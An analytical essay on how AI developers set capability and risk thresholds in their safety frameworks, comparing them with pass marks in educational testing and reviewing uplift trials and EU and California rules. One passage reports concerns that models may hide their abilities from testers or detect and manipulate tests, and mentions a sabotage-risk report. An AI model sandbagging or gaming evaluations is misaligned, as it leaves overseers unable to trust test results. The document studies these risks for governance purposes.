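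Nobody could settle this by measuring the speed-up to two decimal places. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range for the speed-up as roughly 1.3 to 3. The threshold lies well inside that range, so estimates of 1.97 and 2.03 would be equally good evidence that Anthropic had crossed it. The result also depends on the baseline period. Anthropic's policy compares the present pace with the fastest pace it sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to the research. If one baseline gives 1.97, a baseline in which progress was 10 percent faster gives about 1.8.

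These are the same problems that Ann and Ben face near a pass mark of 70, and they would remain even if two were exactly the right number. This scale might have a natural break, which Glass thought would be rare in education. Progress will keep accelerating if each improvement in AI speeds up research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, but if by less, the acceleration will die away. Anthropic seems to have such a break in mind, because its definition also requires that the trend look likely to lead to "even greater acceleration". But it doesn't derive the factor of two from any estimate of where the break is.

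So the number is a matter of judgment, and the published reasons would support 1.8 or 2.5 about as well. It isn't capricious the way a customary 70 percent is, because a doubling of AI progress would alarm most people who think about the subject, while a 5 percent rise wouldn't.

Under Anthropic's policy, once the company concludes that a model has crossed this threshold, it must obtain a full external review of any risk report on that model that it redacts significantly. Its own leaders also decide whether the redactions are significant. METR got extensive access in 2026, although there had been no finding that the threshold had been crossed. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers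 speed up. That may be a good reason, but the redactions leave readers unable to check whether the company's judgment about the threshold was sound.

### How much risk is acceptable?

A more basic complaint is that the developers haven't said what level of risk their thresholds are meant to prevent. A risk threshold would state this directly, as a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. For example, a company might refuse to release any model that raised the yearly chance of a disaster killing a thousand people by more than 1 in 10,000. It could then work out which abilities would push the risk over that limit.

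In December 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents can kill people. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

The scores are judgments too, and a company could state a risk limit and still choose a foolish one. But the gap matters, because the same ability can produce very different risks. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to make a certain weapon, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding. The risk that at least one succeeds is about 1 percent a year. A model that makes each of them ten times as likely to succeed raises that risk to nearly 10 percent. If only ten people try, the same model raises the risk from 0.01 percent to 0.1 percent. A threshold defined only by the tenfold uplift would be the same in both situations.

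The frameworks do refer to acceptable risk. OpenAI requires that risks be "sufficiently minimized", and in September 2025 Google DeepMind added "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" to its description of how it assesses models. Under this language someone has to decide whether a risk is acceptable, but an outsider can't tell from it which risks the company would refuse to take.

The link between Anthropic's capability thresholds and acceptable risk has become looser. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that the first policy paired each capability level with the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and has said it can't commit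 to the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while careless ones carried on, the world might end up less safe.

That is a serious argument about when a company should stop, but not about where the threshold should be, and it makes the threshold harder to assess. Shepard would have asked what decision the standard was for. When a pass mark decides who gets a licence, one can at least weigh the harm of passing unqualified candidates against the harm of failing qualified ones. If the safeguards triggered by crossing an AI threshold depend partly on what competitors do, weighing the mistakes also requires assumptions about the competitors.

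The critics' strongest complaint seems to be the one about acceptable risk. Vague words and unexplained numbers leave a range of possible thresholds, and Kane would narrow that range by ruling out choices that would defeat the threshold's purpose. But without a stated level of acceptable risk, it is hard to say that any threshold in the range is too high.

### Moving the threshold

The complaint that comes closest to a charge of caprice is that companies can revise their own thresholds. Anthropic put out five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026, and Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024. A company that can rewrite a threshold just before a model reaches it is only weakly bound by it, and if the company gives no reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the change is a correction or an excuse.

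The companies usually give some reason, so the record doesn't support the charge in its simplest form. Anthropic, for example, keeps a public list of changes to its policy. After the policy's first year, the company admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and it lengthened the permitted interval from three months to six so that staff wouldn't rush the tests. Avoiding rushed tests is a relevant reason for a longer interval, but it would support five months as well as six.

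Some of the reasons given for changing thresholds are weak. In May 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". In the entry, it didn't name any model that the old wording would have misclassified, or say whether the new threshold is easier or harder to reach. Anthropic said that the April clarification about doubling didn't significantly change the policy's substance. That's fair if the original wording already referred to AI progress as a whole, as it seems to. But for anyone who had read it as referring to researchers' productivity, the clarification raised the threshold from a twofold gain to something like a ninefold one.

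Google DeepMind's latest revision drew milder criticism. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a 2026 commentary, is favourable overall and welcomes the new tracked levels, but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability. It also notes that the revision was the company's only update without a press release. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's 2025 version didn't describe the tests in detail, and the company hadn't yet specified how it would respond to a model at the Critical level.

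Changing a threshold can also be responsible, since knowledge about AI changes much faster than knowledge about reading. The timing of a change and the explanation given for it matter more than the number of versions.

### The developers' defence

Developers mostly accept that their thresholds are rough. They argue that a capability threshold is a workable proxy for risk while the science matures. Nobody has a record of past AI-assisted pandemics to use in calculating the chance of one, and a company can't measure how many people would attempt an attack. But it can test what a team of biologists can do with a model before releasing it. Anthropic makes a similar point about automated research. It tests only for AI research, partly because this is easier to assess than research in other fields. It also hopes its recommendations will become "increasingly specific over time".

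This is a reasonable defence of measuring ability first, but it doesn't rule out also publishing a rough limit on risk, along with the company's guesses about the number of attackers, so that others can criticise them. A licensing board doesn't know exactly how much worse a false positive is than a false negative either, but it can still say whether it thinks the ratio is closer to two or ten.

Vague thresholds can still lead companies to act. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in an unreleased model called Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal evaluations and on experts' assessments. Although no score had forced the decision, OpenAI treated its own doubt as enough reason to warn the public.

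Anthropic had done something similar in February, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed a threshold for automated research that was then in force. But it admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". So it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This is a sensible way to treat a borderline case, because the exact position of the line matters less if the developer takes some of the precautions meant for the dangerous side when it can't tell which side a model is on.

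The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, rejects the defence on more basic grounds, arguing that the frameworks imply unreasonable confidence. A proxy is useful only if the developer notices that a model has reached the threshold before the harm is done, and has working safeguards in place by then. If a model can hide its abilities from its testers, or becomes dangerous in a way nobody thought to test, a better-worded threshold won't help. Anthropic concedes part of this, writing that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

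MIRI's objection would apply even to a threshold with a flawless derivation, just as a perfect pass mark is useless on a test whose answers have leaked. It therefore isn't really a complaint about arbitrariness, but it does weaken the developers' request for time, because they may not get the chance to learn from a mistake as a school district can.

The developers' defence also leaves them judging their own models in the meantime. Anthropic acknowledges that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate.

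## Do the replies to Glass rescue AI thresholds?

Popham argued that people can set a standard by judgment without acting on a whim, and AI developers could say the same of their thresholds. A company might show a group of biologists what a model can do, ask them at what point they would start to worry, and have good reasons for setting its threshold there. But it is hard to tell whether a company has done this. Anyone who doubts the pass marks from the O'Hare meeting on insurance exams can look up how many people rated the questions and which percentages they could choose from. AI developers have published much less. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that none of twelve developers documented how it decided how much risk to accept, and almost none mentioned asking outsiders for guidance.

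A few companies had at least said how large a harm they wanted to prevent. xAI's figure was more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI's was thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's figures were at least ten times xAI's, and neither company said how likely such a disaster would have to be before it held a model back.

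Missing documentation doesn't prove that anyone was careless, and several companies have revised their frameworks since. But if a developer doesn't publish its reasons, outsiders can't tell whether its threshold is arbitrary.

### The decision to release a model

Scriven replied to Glass that a flawed standard is better than none. Shepard accepted this only where the test is valid, somebody will make the decision anyway, and the standard does more good than harm.

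Once a company has trained a model, it must either release it or hold it back, whether or not it has set a threshold. Without a threshold, its executives would decide when they already had a model to sell. The case for a standard is therefore stronger for AI than for a high school diploma, where the state already had course grades to go by.

Validity is more doubtful. A driving examiner can watch the candidate drive, but nobody can test a model by letting a volunteer build a biological weapon with its help. The forum post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that developers must therefore rely on proxies. Written benchmarks are cheap but don't show whether a determined person could put the knowledge to use. Trials with human participants come closer to showing this, but they are expensive, and the participants may have little in common with likely attackers.

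Whether a flawed threshold does more good than harm depends on how the company uses it. If crossing it leads the company to add safeguards, a mistake in the cautious direction does fairly little harm. Some biologists will find that the model refuses legitimate questions, and the company can correct this later. A rough threshold is easy to defend for that purpose, but harder to defend if managers treat a result just below the line as permission to release, because they might then release a model that would have worried them without the line. Scriven's reply therefore works better for thresholds that trigger extra caution than for thresholds that companies use as proof of safety.

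### Starting from a limit on risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes the nearest AI equivalent of deriving a cut score from the harm that mistakes would cause. A company or regulator would first set a risk threshold. Analysts would then build a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI model's abilities to harm. They would use it to set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed the risk threshold unless the company added safeguards.

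For example, suppose that n groups a year try to make a weapon that could kill thousands of people, and each has a probability p of succeeding without AI. A model that multiplies everyone's chances by u adds about n × p × (u − 1) to the yearly risk, as long as the risk is small. If the company won't add more than L, then

largest acceptable uplift = 1 + L / (n × p)

The table gives the result when p is 1 in 10,000.

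| Limit on added risk per year | 2 groups try | 10 groups try | 50 groups try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.02 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.005 | 1.001 | 1.0002 |

This is better than picking an uplift of 2 just because it sounds serious. Anyone who disagrees with the threshold can say which number they would change. A company could also use the same limit for biological weapons and cyberattacks, so it didn't accidentally tolerate far more risk from one than the other.

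But somebody has to supply the value of L, and Koessler and colleagues say this means weighing a model's benefits against its harms and deciding how much the cost of safeguards should count. It also means deciding how many needless restrictions are worth accepting to avoid one dangerous release, which is the choice of α and β that Glass complained about.

AI companies could copy limits from other industries, but those limits vary enormously. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ran from 1 in a million, in British rules on transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion, in Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels. Most regulators seem to have taken their limits from other industries or countries. Maritime regulators, for instance, worked out how much benefit should outweigh a death by looking at aviation,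 which had good statistics and an excellent safety record. Each borrowed limit then rests on another limit, a regress Glass would have recognised. If an AI company borrowed even the looser British limit, the bottom row of the table shows that it would have to reject a model that improved ten groups' chances by more than a tenth of a percent, a difference no realistic trial could detect.

Somebody also has to estimate n and p. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to do this with a panel of experts, as the nuclear industry does. The experts investigate and discuss each quantity in the risk model, then estimate it for several levels of AI ability and say how confident they are. This closely resembles an Angoff meeting, but how many groups will attempt an attack is a question of fact, so a panel can be wrong about it in a way that no panel can be wrong about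 a "true" pass mark.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed a version with several tiers of expected harm, each tied to particular safeguards. It argued that naming an "unacceptable" tier forces people to decide how much risk they will accept, which seems to be the main attraction of the approach. But the approach can't make that decision for them. Koessler and colleagues themselves wanted risk thresholds to inform but not determine capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable.

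### A trial with 153 novices

A company with an agreed limit on uplift would still have to measure the uplift. The largest public attempt to do so in a real biology laboratory shows how hard this is. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without the models' usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

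From June 26 to August 22, 2025, the participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resembled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They got safety training and a short course on using AI, but nobody taught them laboratory techniques or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four participants with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed all three. This is weak evidence in either direction, because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. They later calculated that, at the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

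Other results slightly favoured AI. About 69 percent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 55 percent of the others, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis devised after the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

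The trial also had cut scores. To pass a pipetting exercise, participants had to keep their errors within 5 percent. Few managed this at first, so on the second day the organisers added an easier standard of 10 percent, which was enough to move on to the next tasks. After the trial ended, but before anyone knew which results belonged to which group, they also changed the amount of virus that counted as success. These decisions were reasonable, but the measured uplift depends on what counts as success. It was 0.79 for completing all three core tasks and 1.25 for growing cells.

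Suppose that a much larger trial had shown the uplift to be exactly 1.42. With ten groups of attackers, that would be acceptable under a limit of 1 in 1,000 but not under a limit of 1 in 10,000. The trial couldn't show which limit is right or how many attackers there are. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices.

Anthropic had used a threshold of 5 in its own trial of Claude Opus 4, which tested help with acquiring and planning to use a biological weapon. According to the forum post *AI and biological risk*, the research group Epoch AI found it unclear where the company's uplift thresholds came from. Even the top of the range from Hong and colleagues, 2.62, is well below 5, but it would exceed a threshold of 2. The two trials also tested different tasks, so the same uplift may be more worrying in one than in the other.

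The participants used models from mid-2025, so the trial doesn't show what current models can do. A new trial would give a more relevant number, but the company would still have to decide whether that number was too high.

### When every step is small

Glass proposed judging by change instead of arguing about absolute levels. Many AI developers already do something similar. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that companies increasingly look at "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to some baseline. The baseline might be what people can do without AI, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model or a competitor's model.

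The choice of baseline matters a great deal when models improve by small steps. Suppose a company approves any model that raises the risk by no more than 10 percent over the last one, and each new model raises it by exactly 10 percent. After eight models the risk has more than doubled, and after 24 it is nearly ten times the original. A company that releases a model every two months would reach that level in four years without breaking its rule. If it instead measured each model against the original risk and refused to let that risk double, it would reject the eighth model.

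Testing might not reveal the drift. The trial with 153 novices could easily have missed a doubling, so a trial of that size would have almost no chance of detecting a 10 percent step.

Comparing models with competitors' models makes the problem worse. If two companies each allow themselves 10 percent more risk than the other's latest model, the risk from both can keep rising while each truthfully reports that its model is only slightly riskier than the other's. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

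European transport regulators have a stricter rule about change, known by its French initials as GAMAB. A new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing ones. This prevents drift because it allows no increase in risk. An AI developer could follow it by making sure new safeguards fully offset the added risk from a model's new abilities. But the rule assumes the existing risk is acceptable, which some critics of AI companies would deny.

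A fixed baseline therefore avoids the worst problem with judging by change, but the company still has to choose how far above the baseline is too far. Glass admitted this difficulty in his own proposal.

### Candidates who mark their own exams

In educational testing, the people who set the pass mark seldom have to reach it themselves, whereas AI developers usually choose the threshold, test the model and decide whether it has crossed it. A testing board may set a bad pass mark because it is careless or short of time, but a developer could lose billions of dollars if its model crosses the threshold, and the board has no comparable financial stake in a candidate's result.

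A risk threshold doesn't remove this conflict of interest. A company with a fixed limit of 1 in 1,000 could estimate that two groups would attempt an attack instead of ten, and nobody could easily prove it wrong. In the earlier example, that change raises the largest acceptable uplift from 2 to 6. Koessler and colleagues foresaw that risk thresholds would tempt companies to produce low estimates. They suggested that regulators could check the estimates or require companies to use outside assessors, and that each assessor could estimate only one step in the chain to harm, which would make it harder for any one person to skew the overall estimate.

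The possible harm is also much greater with AI than with licensing. In the earlier licensing example, if passing an incompetent candidate were a thousand times as bad as failing a competent one, the best cut score would be about 94.5, and more than 99 percent of the competent candidates would fail. The board would then need a better test. If competent and incompetent candidates averaged 90 and 30 instead of 70 and 50, the same ratio would put the cut score at about 71.5, and only about 3 percent of the competent candidates would fail. When one kind of mistake could be catastrophic, AI developers may do more good by improving their tests than by arguing about where to put the threshold.

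AI thresholds are hard to improve without past cases. SEPTA could check its running test against officers' physical performance, and a licensing board can follow its candidates' careers. But nobody has a set of models that caused catastrophes to compare with a set that didn't, so Kane's advice to look for outside evidence at both ends of the range is hard to follow.

Expert judgment has to fill the gap, and Hong and colleagues' trial provides a rare check on it. Before the results were known, subject experts and practised forecasters predicted that 27 percent of the participants with AI and 12 percent of those without it would complete the core tasks. About 5 and 7 percent did, respectively. The predictions overestimated both the novices' ability and how much AI would help them. These errors were on the side of caution, but future predictions could be too low.

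### What Europe and California require

Two sets of rules now push developers to give reasons. In the European Union, the AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". They can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, and its thresholds are covered in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A company that signs must sort risks into tiers that are measurable and defined at least partly by a model's abilities. For each risk, at least one tier has to be higher than the model has reached. The company must also:

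- describe and justify the tiers and how it uses them, and justify why using them keeps the risk acceptable
- describe in general terms the safeguards it would need at each tier
- estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far, with its assumptions
- leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail
- keep a log of how and why it changes its framework

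Before putting a model on the market, the company must give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This would partly meet Mowshowitz's complaint that Anthropic hadn't said which test result would have changed its mind, at least in the company's disclosures to regulators. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that the AI Office sees the whole framework, while the public gets a summary.

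The code also normally requires companies to give independent evaluators access to a model after its release, and companies usually can't delay the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that under the code companies choose their own level of acceptable risk but have to fix it in advance, so they can't adjust it when a release is near. They must also estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but the estimate can be a word such as "moderate". A company could therefore follow the code with tiers nearly as vague as the thresholds critics already complain about, though it would have to defend them in writing to a regulator.

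California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to write, publish and follow a safety framework. According to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), each developer must disclose in its framework how it "defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk". *SB 53* also requires developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

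California's law calls for companies to explain their method for setting thresholds, while the European code also calls for them to justify the thresholds they choose. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation. The fine might discourage companies from setting precise thresholds, because it is easier to prove that a company ignored a threshold of 2 than one of "significant" uplift.

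Governments can also set the number themselves, but they face the same difficulty. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An American executive order, since rescinded, set its reporting threshold ten times higher. The experts who chaired the drafting of the European chapter had assumed that its duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the EU's threshold within a few years, in which case it would no longer pick out the most advanced ones.

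### What the experts agree on

If developers have too much at stake to set their own thresholds and governments are unsure where to put them, a panel of independent experts seems the obvious alternative. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in late 2024 how much they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. The statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds had the lowest average, −1.43. Giving the task to governments alone averaged −0.42, while giving it to panels that included companies, governments, researchers and affected people averaged 1.08. The experts also strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54) and that thresholds should be justified (1.42).

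They agreed much less about what would count as a justification. They favoured basing capability thresholds on descriptions of how harm could come about (1.05), with weaker support for trials of human uplift (0.61) and for deriving them from risk thresholds (0.54). No method stood out for setting risk thresholds, since expert opinion, other industries' limits and cost-benefit analysis all scored about 0.6.

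Private-sector respondents were neutral about deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds (−0.08), while other respondents mildly supported it (0.70). The private-sector group was small and included more than AI developers, so this is at most weak evidence that companies like the idea less than the people who would oversee them.

A later study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), did ask experts for numbers. Over three rounds, 272 experts estimated the chances of various harms. They judged that if companies and governments carried on as usual, 18 of the 24 risks would each have more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Spread evenly over five years, 10 percent is about 2 percent a year, some 20,000 times the British limit for an accident killing 1,000 people, although a financial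 loss of $100 billion isn't really comparable to such an accident.

These experts estimated how large the risks are, and the earlier group rated statements about how to set thresholds. Neither group set a threshold, so neither study shows how far apart two panels' thresholds would be. Linn's test for cut scores would be easy to adapt. Two panels with no stake in the result could receive the same description of a harm and the same evidence about attackers, then independently decide how much uplift they would accept. If the panels chose 1.5 and 2, a developer that had chosen 5 would have to explain why its threshold was higher, but if they chose 1.5 and 50, the developer's critics would have no better number to offer.
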